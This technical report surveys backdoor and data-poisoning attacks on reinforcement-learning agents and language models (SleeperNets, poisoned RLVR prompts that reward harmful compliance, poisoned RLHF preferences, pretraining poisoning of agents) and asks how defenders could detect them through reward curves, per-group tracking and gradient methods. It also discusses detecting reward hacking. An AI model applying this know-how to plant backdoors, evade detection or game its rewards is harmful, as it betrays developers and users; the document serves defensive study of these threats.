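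### Why a fixed bonus can leave a trace

TrojDRL, an early backdoor attack from 2019, inserted its trigger into some training observations. In those states it fixed the reward at +c if the agent took the target action and −c otherwise. Rathbun and colleagues show that such fixed rewards can spoil the agent's behaviour on the clean task, whatever the value of c.

Their counterexample has a fast and a slow route to a goal that pays c. Both pass through one intermediate state, and the slow route passes through a second. In any intermediate state, the trigger appears with probability β, the poisoning rate, and an agent that has learned the backdoor then collects the bonus c. With discount factor γ, the expected returns during the poisoned training are:

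- fast route: γβc + γ²c
- slow route: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

The slow route is better by γ²c(β + γ − 1), which is positive whenever γ > 1 − β. The extra stop delays the goal by one step, which reduces the goal's value by a fraction 1 − γ, but it adds another chance of a bonus, worth a fraction β of the goal's undelayed value.

With β = 0.05 and a common discount factor of γ = 0.99, γ is well above the threshold of 0.95. If c = 1, the fast route earns about 1.030 and the slow one 1.069, so the agent learns to take the slow one. On the clean task, which has no bonuses, the fast route is worth 0.980 and the slow one 0.970, so the agent loses 1% of its return by visiting the place where it sometimes received a bonus.

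In a larger environment with many such detours, the losses could add up, and episodes would become longer than necessary. The logged return, which includes the bonuses, would also be higher than the return on protected test episodes. That gap is better evidence of tampering than episode length, because agents trained without tampering also take unnecessary steps.

At γ = 0.99, if the attacker's bonus equals the goal reward, the problem arises only when the attacker poisons more than 1% of states, and most recent attacks poison less. But attackers often need a bonus much larger than the honest rewards. If the bonus is five times the goal reward, the calculated threshold falls to 0.2%.

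Rathbun and colleagues also found that a larger bonus strengthened the backdoor but hurt normal performance. In Car Racing, a driving game, a fixed bonus of 5 left the agent with 96.2% of an unpoisoned agent's return, but the backdoor worked only 18.1% of the time. Raising the bonus to 10 made the backdoor work 73.0% of the time but cut the clean return to 26.6%. Someone who knew roughly what a competent driver scores would have rejected that agent.

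### Rewards adjusted after the episode

SleeperNets, the attack Rathbun and colleagues propose, edits the record of a finished episode. It adjusts the reward at a triggered step so that only the choice of action there matters, and compensates in the step before. The bonus then cancels out of the value of every state without a trigger. In the counterexample, the second stop no longer brings a benefit, and the fast route is better again. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, with exact adjustments, a policy is optimal for the ordinary states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal on the clean task. In practice, the attack estimates the values from recorded episodes, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

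The six test environments were two Atari games, Car Racing, a motorway-merging task, a simulated robot car and a Bitcoin-trading task. Clean return is reported as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100%.

| Environment | Cap on observations poisoned | SleeperNets: attack success | SleeperNets: clean return | Fixed bonus: attack success | Fixed bonus: clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
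| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Qbert | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Trade BTC | 0.005% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |

The fixed-bonus columns show a version of TrojDRL that doesn't interfere with the agent's actions, and each attack appears at its best setting. Fixed bonuses did well in the Atari games, where earlier researchers had tested them, so those games are a poor test of whether an attack leaves traces.

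Rathbun and colleagues also plotted the poisoned agent's return during training alongside an unpoisoned agent's. They describe the two curves as indistinguishable in Highway Merge and Safety Car. A victim would make the same comparison, but it isn't very sensitive. Each result averages three runs, and in Safety Car the standard deviation between runs was 25.4% of the clean return, so a real loss of 10% could easily go unnoticed.

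The attack works only within a fairly narrow range of poisoning rates. In Highway Merge, it succeeded 1.1% of the time when it poisoned 0.1% of observations and 95.1% of the time at 0.25%. At 5%, clean return fell to 77.4%. In the main experiments, the attacker stopped tampering while the backdoor had a 100% success rate, which cut the actual share of poisoned observations to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in the trading task. A defender who samples records late in training would probably find no poisoned observations.

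Rathbun and colleagues measured stealth only by whether the agent's return was preserved, and they ran no detector. A detector might check individual rewards, gradients or the agent's internal activations. For agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, it might also check that model's errors.

Individual rewards seem especially promising for detection, because the attacker's adjustments can be huge. Suppose a game pays 0 or 1 per step and the agent can expect about 50 more points from its current position. With γ = 0.99, an exact adjustment would set the reward at the triggered step to about −48.5 and add about 48.5 to the step before. The two changes nearly cancel in the return but would be obvious in a list of rewards. Rathbun and colleagues concede that a victim who scans for outliers might detect the attack more easily. But the attacker can use smaller changes. In Breakout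 and Safety Car, the attack's success rate stayed at 100% in a setting where, according to the paper, rewards change no more than under the fixed-bonus attacks.

Editing the record after the episode also means that the learner trains on different rewards from the ones the environment issued. A defender who logs rewards both when the environment issues them and when the learner uses them would find a difference at every altered step, unless the attacker controls both logs.

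*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) required every attack it compared, including SleeperNets, to keep altered rewards between the lowest and highest honest rewards seen so far. A scan for values outside that range would then find nothing, although a reward within it can still be wrong for its state. The measure of stealth was again the return on the clean task. Results varied greatly between environments, and Highway Merge was difficult to attack. The paper suggests this is because rewards there are only positive, agents learn the task very quickly, and a crash ends the episode at once. Developers who can choose how to define a task might therefore make backdoors harder to plant by keeping the range of rewards narrow.

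### From simulated to physical robots

More recent attacks define stealth in much the same way. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used the reward signal to plant backdoors in agents trained on classic control tasks and in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Hopper. Without the trigger, performance fell by 2.18% in Hopper and 4.59% in Walker2D, a two-legged robot. With the trigger, it fell by up to 82.31% and 71.27%.

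These figures compare the agent's performance and don't test any detector. They suggest, though, that return would be a weak test for an attack. In five of the six SleeperNets environments, the standard deviation between runs was between 6% and 25% of the clean return. If returns in Hopper and Walker2D vary by a similar amount, nobody could attribute a loss of 2% or 5% in a single run to an attack.

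*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor attack on a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that uses a camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR) to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The attacker can place a printed patch on the floor for the camera to see but can't control the laser readings, so the policy receives the same patch with different readings each time. Huang and colleagues trained the policy on many variants of the patch to make the backdoor less dependent on those readings.

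The robots were all trained in a simulator. With PPO as the learning algorithm, the unpoisoned robot reached its goal in 91.1% of trials. The backdoored robot reached it in 89.1% of trials without the patch, and carried out the attacker's manoeuvre in 83.5% of trials with the patch. With TRPO, a related algorithm, the unpoisoned robot succeeded in 93.4% of trials and the backdoored one in 90.7% without the patch, and the attack worked 76.3% of the time.

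SleeperNets scored 100% in simulation but triggered the intended behaviour in only 21.3% of trials on the PPO robot in a real room. This comparison may be unfair because SleeperNets depends on altered rewards, and the study's threat model forbids changes to the reward function.

Stealth here means the finished robot's success rate when the patch is absent. A defender would struggle to use this measure even with an unpoisoned robot for comparison. They would need about 3,500 trials with each robot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 89.1% from 91.1% at the usual 5% significance level.

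The training process offers better clues. The attack poisons 5% of steps, ten times the largest budget in the main SleeperNets experiments. It starts from a policy that already navigates well, so a dip in return would stand out more than it would midway through learning. It also adds a term to the training objective that pushes the policy towards the target action. Adding this term requires control of the update, although Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small fraction of the training data. An audit of the training code could find the term.

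The choice of steps may reveal the attack even more clearly. Huang and colleagues poison the steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because these influence the policy most. A defender who saved the camera images and checked those from the most influential steps would find the patch in nearly all of them.

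## What do the training curves of a language model show under attack?

In most of the attacks on games and robots, the attacker falsified rewards, so the logged return could differ from the return on protected test episodes. Guo and colleagues attack a language model by adding 200 poisoned prompts to the training set, without changing the verifier or falsifying any rewards. A developer who rescored every rollout with a protected copy of the verifier would get the same rewards and find nothing wrong.

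### Two hundred poisoned prompts

Each poisoned prompt combines a harmful request with a problem whose answer the verifier can check. The prompt is worded so that a response that complies with the request also reaches the checkable answer, while a refusal ends before reaching it. Responses that comply and solve the problem therefore get a positive advantage and refusals a negative one, which makes the policy more likely to comply when the trigger is present. Training needs a few compliant responses to start from, and Guo and colleagues show that safety-trained models produce some if sampled often enough.

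The clean training sets contained about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding tasks, so the poisoned prompts made up 1.5% to 2.4% of the data. Guo and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters for five epochs (passes through the data), with eight responses per prompt. The table gives the mathematics results, with clean training first and poisoned training second in each column.

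| Model | Attack success | Safety score without trigger | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.5% / 74.4% | 32.5 / 32.1 | 62.1% / 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6% / 67.1% | 33.5 / 33.2 | 64.7% / 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.2% / 64.3% | 37.1 / 36.8 | 68.5% / 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.7% / 73.2% | 28.2 / 27.6 | 21.3% / 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7% / 75.7% | 22.6 / 22.1 | 37.9% / 38.1% |

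The attack counts as a success if at least one of eight responses is harmful, whereas the other two columns are averages over responses. If every response had the same independent chance of being harmful, a 67.1% success rate would mean only about 13% of responses were harmful. The true average is probably higher because some requests produce harmful responses more easily than others. According to the paper's summary, the trigger degrades safety by 73% on average. In its main results, attack success is about 54 percentage points higher after poisoned training than after clean training, averaged over all models and tasks.

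The wording of the trigger accounts for some of the remaining effect. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5 7B model complied with 2% of requests asked directly and 18% of requests with the trigger added. The backdoored model complied with 59% of requests with the trigger.

The safety score measures how well a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Across the fifteen combinations of model and task, poisoning changed the safety score by at most 0.6 points and task accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Clean training sometimes lowered the safety score much more. Llama 3's fell from 27.6 to 22.6 after training on unpoisoned mathematics problems, so a developer who took a falling safety score as a sign of poisoning would have suspected a clean run.

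### The curves during training

Guo and colleagues plotted the average reward and entropy of the whole run and reported "no significant deviations" between poisoned and clean training. But the spread of rewards on the poisoned prompts fell as the model learned the backdoor.

The spread of 0-or-1 rewards is widest when half of the responses succeed and is zero when all of them do. Since GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results, the attacker prefers prompts that produce both successes and failures. When Guo and colleagues stopped selecting for a wide spread, attack success dropped by 16 to 19 points on three benchmarks. Effective poisoned prompts therefore start with a wide spread, which shrinks as the policy learns to comply.

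An unpoisoned problem of medium difficulty follows the same path once the policy learns to solve it. The falling spread is evidence that the policy has learned to earn reward on these prompts, but it could have done so by learning a legitimate skill such as algebra. Also, Guo and colleagues could plot the curve only because they knew which prompts they had planted.

### Why the average barely moves

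An invented example shows how little an attack can move the reward curve. Suppose a batch has 256 prompts, 2% of them poisoned (about five), and the mean reward on the poisoned prompts rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The batch mean then rises by 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. If the mean rewards of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.35, the batch mean has a standard error of 0.35/√256, or about 0.022. The attack moves the curve by roughly half a standard error, which is less than the usual difference between two neighbouring batches.

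Averaging over more batches reduces the noise. To detect a change of 0.012 at three standard errors, a developer would need to compare about 60 batches from before the change with 60 from after it. A run with 8,200 prompts and five epochs has only about 160 batches. Comparing each prompt with itself in a later epoch would remove much of this noise, because it avoids mixing easy and hard prompts, but it would not remove the effect of learning. In the mathematics runs of Guo and colleagues, clean training raised test accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, several times the 0.012 that the poisoned prompts add in the example.

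### Tracking reward by group

A developer could instead draw a separate reward curve for each data source or cluster of similar prompts. The next table continues the example with 200 poisoned prompts in a set of 8,200 and shows how much the attack would raise the mean reward of different groups over a full epoch. The standard error assumes the same standard deviation of 0.35.

| Group | Poisoned share | Rise in mean reward | Standard error |
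|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned prompts alone | 100% | 0.60 | 0.025 |
| A cluster of 1,000 that contains all of them | 20% | 0.12 | 0.011 |
| A random group of 200 | about 2% | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| The whole training set | about 2% | 0.015 | 0.004 |

The attack would be obvious if the grouping were perfect, but random grouping would hide it and the extra curves wouldn't help the developer. The cluster of 1,000 is harder to interpret. Its rise of 0.12 is more than ten standard errors, so it is certainly real, but a group of honest problems might improve by that much too. The developer needs to know whether this group improved in an unusual way, which the noise in its mean can't show.

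Grouping by source suits an attacker who uploads a small poisoned dataset that the developer then mixes with others. It requires only that the developer keep a record of where each prompt came from. An attacker can weaken it by hiding the 200 prompts in a useful dataset of 2,000, where they would raise the mean by 0.06. Grouping by similarity of text doesn't depend on such records, but someone has to choose the measure of similarity before knowing what the poisoned prompts have in common. Topic would be a poor choice here, because the checkable half of each poisoned prompt is an ordinary problem from the same task as the clean data. (A filter based on each sample's gradient might avoid the need to choose groups in advance.)

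The poisoned prompts in this attack would be fairly easy to group. Guo and colleagues concede that their triggers are long instructions, which makes them easier to search for than the short triggers common in other attacks, even when the attacker varies the style. Two hundred prompts containing long, similar passages should stand out in a search for near-duplicates, and that search could run before training.

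The rollouts also provide evidence. The attack works by rewarding harmful responses, so the policy must write many of them during training. A developer who saved the rollouts could find these responses with a harmfulness classifier, and could start reading with a cluster whose reward had climbed suspiciously. This search would work less well for a backdoor whose target behaviour looks harmless, such as a slight preference for one software library.

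### Defences that ignore the training run

Guo and colleagues tested four existing defences, all of which act on the finished model or its inputs. The figures below compare attack success rates for the RLVR backdoor and one planted by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates example responses. Both backdoors used 200 poisoned samples and were tested in a 3-billion-parameter model on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

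| Defence | SFT backdoor | RLVR backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO: adds a protective suffix to the prompt | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Self-Reminder: adds a sentence about refusing harmful requests | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| CleanGen: replaces tokens that a second model finds much less likely | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| CROW: fine-tunes on clean samples to keep the layers' activations consistent | 23.5% | 61.0% |

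CleanGen and CROW specifically target backdoors and work well on the SFT version, but they have little effect on the RLVR one. Guo and colleagues argue that RL changes the model's decision policy, whereas SFT creates a shallower association between trigger and response. Another possible reason, at least for CleanGen, is that RL amplifies responses the original model could already produce. The second model may then assign reasonably high probabilities to the individual tokens, even if the whole response used to be rare.

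In ordinary tests without the trigger, supervised fine-tuning also lowered the safety score more than RLVR did, by 8.1 points (from 33.6 to 25.5) compared with 1.5. A developer who relies on tests of the finished model because they caught earlier backdoors may therefore be overconfident that they would catch one planted through RLVR.

### Poisoned preferences

If an attacker corrupts the preference data used in RLHF, the developer can look for signs of it first in the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs, and later in the policy's training curves.

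In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants a chatbot to mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably. They added planted pairs to two public preference datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of answers from Reddit. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a malicious annotator who adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used RankPoison, which only flips existing labels and aims to make responses longer so that they take more compute to generate.

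The three attacks had little effect on scores in the usual accuracy test. Each pair of figures in the table gives the clean reward model's score first and the poisoned model's second.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | A test aimed at the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company mentions, assistant data | 4.6% | 71.8% / 71.8% | Planted response beats a good honest one: 22.2% / 87.8% |
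| Company mentions, Reddit data | 1% | 72.6% / 72.7% | The same test: 64.7% / 89.8% |
| Harmful responses after a trigger | 0.5% | 73.1% / 74.5% | Safer response wins with the trigger present: 73.3% / 42.5% |
| Longer responses | 5% | 69.9% / 69.0% | Longer response wins: 41.5% / 50.2% |

The last column is useful only to someone who knows what the attacker wants, and even they may need a clean model for comparison. For example, a reward model that favours the longer response half the time seems neutral unless it is compared with the clean model, which does so 41.5% of the time.

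Splitting the accuracy test by type of prompt can help reveal poisoning. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used as the trigger a common question word that appeared in fewer than a quarter of the prompts. The reward model's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 60.2% on questions with that word and rose from 69.7% to 70.1% on all other prompts. If the word appeared in exactly a quarter of the test pairs, overall accuracy would fall by only about 2.4 points. The drop is diluted as it is in the reward curve, and splitting the data has the same weakness in both cases. There are countless ways to split a test set, and the developer has no reason to try this one first.

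Wang and colleagues also tried a simple filter that discards the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss (the ones the reward model fits worst). The attack had raised average response length from 63 to 86 tokens, and the filter brought it down to 77. But the share of harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, compared with 7.4% for the clean model. RankPoison avoids flipping labels when the flip would give the reward model a very high loss, so the filter probably removed many clean but difficult pairs along with some poisoned ones.

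### From the reward model to the policy

A poisoned reward model doesn't always produce a poisoned policy. Rando and Tramèr trained policies of 7 and 13 billion parameters with PPO and found that, in the standard set-up, the backdoor survived only when about 5% of the preference data was poisoned, ten times the amount that corrupted the reward model. At 3%, the attack failed unless training lasted two epochs or the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. When the attack succeeded, the average reward on prompts without the trigger did not change.

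For company mentions, 1% was often enough. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simple form of RL called Best-of-N, in which the language model writes 32 responses to each prompt and then trains on the one the reward model scores highest. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. They also poisoned the SFT data, so the language model already produced some of the desired responses before RL began.

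A triggered backdoor probably needs more poison because it earns extra reward only on the few prompts that contain the trigger, while a behaviour without a trigger is reinforced on every prompt in the batch. But a behaviour without a trigger is also easier to see. On the assistant data, all six attacks with positive sentiment led the model to mention the attack's target in at least 95% of its top-ranked responses, often with no connection to the question, so reading ten responses would be enough to notice the problem.

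Baumgärtner and colleagues report that reward increased throughout training, so the reward curve would still have looked healthy. The poisoned reward model was scoring the kind of responses it had been trained to prefer. They regard the planted pairs as hard to detect because the text closely resembles the genuine replies. However, a simple count of names might have found them, since about one reply in twenty in the Reddit SFT data was planted and mentioned the same target.

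Scoring the rollouts with a second reward model, trained on preferences from another source, would give a better signal. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned policy's responses, few of the top-ranked responses mentioned the target until most of the policy's responses did. A growing gap between the two models' scores could therefore give early warning. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the gap should be concentrated in the training prompts that contain the trigger, which would also help locate those prompts. Neither team tested the gap as a warning sign, and the scores of two clean reward models will also differ somewhat.

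Later work supports the view that RLHF is relatively hard to backdoor. Guo and colleagues repeated Rando and Tramèr's approach alongside SFT and RLVR, and RLHF produced the weakest backdoors of the three. SFT needed only about 50 samples to match the effect of RLVR. However, PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark for preference learning, again found attacks on preference data feasible.

### How many poisoned examples does an attacker need?

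How much poisoned data moves an average depends on its share of the dataset, but an attacker may need only a certain number of poisoned examples, whatever their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university partners. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

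At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, but 100 were not. For the largest model, these 250 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Similarly, in supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the number of poisoned samples required.

If an attack needs a constant number of poisoned prompts, it becomes harder to detect from averages as the training set grows. If 200 poisoned prompts still suffice in a training set of 100,000, their share falls to 0.2%, and the shift in the earlier batch example shrinks from half a standard error to about a twentieth of one. Putting fewer poisoned samples in each batch may even help the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contained many of them, possibly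 because the model has to be trained on the samples over a certain number of separate updates.

Souly and colleagues did not test RL, and the RL results only partly agree with theirs. Guo and colleagues report that 200 prompts implanted the backdoor regardless of dataset size. But their main training sets differ in size by less than a factor of two, which is much weaker evidence than a hundredfold increase in clean data. The numbers are also hard to compare because 200 prompts produce 8,000 rollouts over five epochs with eight responses each.

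Rando and Tramèr conclude instead that, for RLHF, the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned examples. In their experiments, two epochs at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one epoch at 5%, although training used more poisoned prompts in total. That is a single comparison, and repeating the same prompts may strengthen a backdoor less than adding new ones. To separate the effects of number and rate, they would have had to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed.

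The number of poisoned documents required also depends on the behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* planted a more complicated backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command, and then put the models through clean SFT, preference training and GRPO. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. At 200 times that poisoning rate, it did so on 20.0%. These results come from single runs, and an intermediate rate gave 0.8%, so the lowest figures are noisy.

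An easier trigger, an ordinary kind of file path, worked far better. At the highest poisoning rate, the agent ran the command at least once on 92.0% of triggered prompts after SFT, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after GRPO, the RL stage. RL neither created nor removed this backdoor. No one had tampered with its prompts, rollouts or rewards, so a monitor that looked for tampering in the RL data would have found none.

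## Can gradients single out the poisoned samples?

To plot a reward curve for each group of prompts, a developer has to decide in advance which prompts belong together. Per-sample gradients don't require this grouping. A rollout's gradient is the change that rollout alone would make to the policy's parameters, so a rollout that would train an unusual behavior might stand out even if its reward is ordinary.

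A developer can look at the norm (length) of the whole batch's gradient, the norm of each rollout's gradient, or the direction of each rollout's gradient. For N rollouts, the basic policy-gradient update is

g = (1/N) × Σ A_i s_i, where s_i = ∇ log π(y_i | x_i)

Here s_i, the direction that makes response y_i to prompt x_i more probable, depends only on the text and the current policy. The reward affects the gradient only through the advantage A_i.

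### What the advantage does to gradient norms

In GRPO, when every response in a group gets the same score, the advantages are all zero and the group adds nothing to the batch gradient. In any other group of eight, the squared advantages add up to eight, regardless of how many responses are correct (with two correct, 2 × 1.73² + 6 × 0.58² ≈ 8). The norm of the batch gradient therefore depends heavily on how many groups have mixed results, which changes as the policy learns.

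Suppose 200 groups have mixed results and each contributes a gradient of length 1 in an unrelated direction. Their sum has a length of about √200, or 14.1. Adding five poisoned groups whose gradients all point the same way raises it to √(200 + 25) = 15, an increase of 6%. But if the policy learns to solve the easier problems every time and only 100 groups still have mixed results, the length falls to 10, a drop of 29%. Ordinary learning changes the norm of the batch gradient far more than the attack does, and the norm also spikes suddenly in runs without poisoning.

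The norm of a single rollout's gradient is |A_i| times the length of s_i. A response that is the only success in its group of eight has an advantage of 2.65. The same text in a group with seven successes has an advantage of 0.38, so its gradient is one-seventh as long. The longest gradients would therefore come mostly from rare successes and rare failures. In the attack by Guo and colleagues, these would probably include the first compliant responses, along with every lucky answer to a hard problem. Once all eight responses comply, their advantages and gradients are zero.

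Leaving out the advantage doesn't make the gradient norm a reliable signal. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compared gradient norms for honest responses and responses that earned reward through a loophole. Early in training on mathematics problems, the averages were 0.24 and 0.23, with standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.11. On logic puzzles, the averages were 0.25 and 0.33, but the hacked responses had a standard deviation of 0.45. The remaining option is to use the gradient's direction.

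### Gradient Fingerprint

Wang and colleagues propose Gradient Fingerprint, which sorts responses by the direction of their gradients. It takes prompts and responses from one policy checkpoint and processes them in five steps.

1. Choose layers. The method measures how similar each layer's output is to the previous layer's output, and keeps the five layers with the lowest similarity, where the representation changes most.
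2. Compute gradients. It adds small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to those layers and freezes the rest of the model. It then computes the gradient that would make the response more probable, for the adapters only.
3. Project. A fixed random projection compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers, and the method rescales the result to length 1.
4. Cluster. A standard algorithm, K-means, splits these fingerprints into two clusters.
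5. Label. An expert reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster is the hacked one. In the experiments, a language model (GPT-5.3) stood in for the expert. Every other response gets a score based on its distance from the two centres.

The advantage plays no part in this, so the method can also examine groups in which every response earned the same reward.

The experiments tested reward hacking, not poisoning by an attacker. For mathematics and code, the researchers planted the correct answer in the prompt as a disguised hint. They counted a response as hacked if the model answered correctly with that hint but incorrectly with a false one in its place. For logic, they used multiple-choice questions that the model could get right by guessing, and GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

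Gradient Fingerprint had an F1 of about 0.80 on logic and code. One baseline, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at different points and checks whether the model can already give an accepted answer. Its F1 was about 0.60 on both tasks. The other baseline, a language model that checks the reasoning for cheating, had an F1 of about 0.40 on logic and 0.10 on code. In the early steps on mathematics, TRACE reached at most 0.53 and the language model at most 0.43, and both improved only once the cheating was obvious from the text. The next table compares Gradient Fingerprint on mathematics with clustering on other features.

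| Features used for clustering | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients (Gradient Fingerprint) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Hidden states from the same layers | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The gradients seem to contain information that the text and the hidden states lack. The comparison with TRACE and the reader is a little generous to the gradient method, since neither of the other two gets labelled examples. The labels were also imperfect. On code, GPT-5.3 labelled 94% to 100% of the sampled responses in the better cluster honest, while the test with false hints indicated that 55% to 59% of that cluster was honest. GPT-5.3 still picked the right cluster, because less than 10% of the other one was honest.

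Wang and colleagues also used the method as a filter. They stopped RL on mathematics at step 10, removed the responses that the method flagged, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining correct ones. The model's accuracy without help from the hints rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% after filtering with TRACE and 32.0% with a random selection. A model trained without planted hints reached 48.4%.

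By step 20, 92% of the mathematics responses were hacked and the F1 had fallen to 0.16. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to K-means, which tends to produce clusters of similar size. They consider the failure unimportant in practice, because a developer would want to catch reward hacking before most responses are hacked. A detector that flagged every response as hacked would have had an F1 of about 0.96 at step 20, so the 0.16 probably measures how well the method finds the few remaining honest responses.

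It matters a great deal for poisoning, though, because an attacker who plants 200 prompts among 8,200 produces the opposite imbalance, with about 2% of responses poisoned from the start. If K-means split the responses in half and put all the poisoned ones in one half, about 95% of the flagged responses would be clean and the F1 would be about 0.09. The expert might not notice which half was suspicious, because the 16 responses nearest its centre would probably all be clean. A developer could ask for more, smaller clusters, but someone would then have to read samples from each.

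Runtime may also be a problem. The paper gives an average of 2.8 minutes per sample, down from 10.2 minutes without layer selection. If that is right, a batch of 2,048 rollouts would take one machine about four days.

### Spectral entropy

A detector that scores each sample separately doesn't need the poisoned samples to form a cluster. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for supervised fine-tuning. It uses each sample's gradient at the output layer, which turns the model's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer's weights form a matrix, so the gradient is a matrix too. Its singular values measure how much of the gradient lies along each of several independent directions.

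GradSentry keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns to save time, and computes the 16 largest singular values. It divides each by their sum to get shares p_1 to p_16, and then calculates the normalised spectral entropy:

H = −(Σ p_j log p_j) / log 16

H is 0 if a single direction has the entire share and 1 if all 16 have equal shares. With only two singular values, the divisor is log 2. Values of 9 and 1 give shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.47, while values of 5 and 5 give an entropy of 1. Values of 90 and 10 also give 0.47, because H depends only on the shares.

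Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned samples have higher entropy. They attribute this to a poisoned sample having to preserve normal behaviour on the task and also teach the link between trigger and response, which spreads its gradient over more directions. GradSentry draws a smoothed curve of all the scores and sets the threshold at the dip between the clean and poisoned peaks, or at 0.7 if it finds no clear dip.

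The main tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the samples poisoned. GradSentry caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations. Its F1 was between 97% and 100% on three datasets but only 70% to 73% on the fourth, WebQA. Its true-positive rate stayed at 100% when the researchers varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%, while the F1 of two clustering methods fell to 50% or less once most of the data was poisoned. On clean data, GradSentry wrongly removed less than 1% of samples from three datasets and 10.6% from WebQA.

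With a false-positive rate of 10% and 2% of the data poisoned, about five out of six flagged samples would be clean. GradSentry would therefore be unreliable as an alarm, but it could still work well as a filter, since many developers can do without a tenth of their data.

GradSentry may have achieved these results at least in part by detecting longer answers. The gradient at the output layer is a sum of one matrix per token, each with a single non-zero singular value. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in supervised fine-tuning, the gradient for a three-token answer has at most three non-zero singular values, which limits its entropy to log 3 / log 16, or 0.40. A sample needs at least seven answer tokens to exceed the fallback threshold of 0.7. Answers in question-answering datasets are often only a few words long, while every attack in the tests appended the same sentence inviting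 the user to click on a link.

In RL for language models, responses often run to hundreds of tokens, so clean gradients would already have far more than 16 non-zero singular values. For the method to work there, poisoned rollouts would need higher entropy than clean ones of similar length, and these tests don't show whether they do. The source of the text might also matter. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker writes the target response, and the model may assign it a very low probability. In RL, the policy generates the response, and any token to which it gave a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the gradient.

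The advantage affects this method less than it affects gradient norms. If every token in a response has the same advantage, it multiplies all the singular values equally and leaves their shares unchanged. But an advantage of zero makes every singular value zero. GradSentry replaces zeros with a tiny constant, so the shares would be equal, the entropy would be 1, and the method would flag every response in a group whose rewards are all equal. To avoid this, a developer would have to compute the gradients without the advantage.

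The threshold would also need regular updates as the policy changes. The best threshold varied from about 0.70 to 0.80 across the models Zhao and colleagues tested. But the computation is fairly fast, at 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, checking all 328,000 rollouts in a run with 8,200 prompts, five epochs and eight responses per prompt would take between two and five hours, or more if the responses were longer.

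### Flipped preference labels

Flipping a preference label leaves the text of both responses unchanged, and for simple models its effect on the gradient has an exact formula. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove this formula for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They note that a similar identity, which can be derived in a few lines, holds for linear reward models.

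A linear reward model scores a response as a weighted sum of its features. Let d be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let q be the probability that the model currently gives to the correct preference. The gradient of the usual loss for this pair is −(1 − q)d. If an attacker flips the label, the gradient becomes qd, a change of d regardless of what the model has learned so far.

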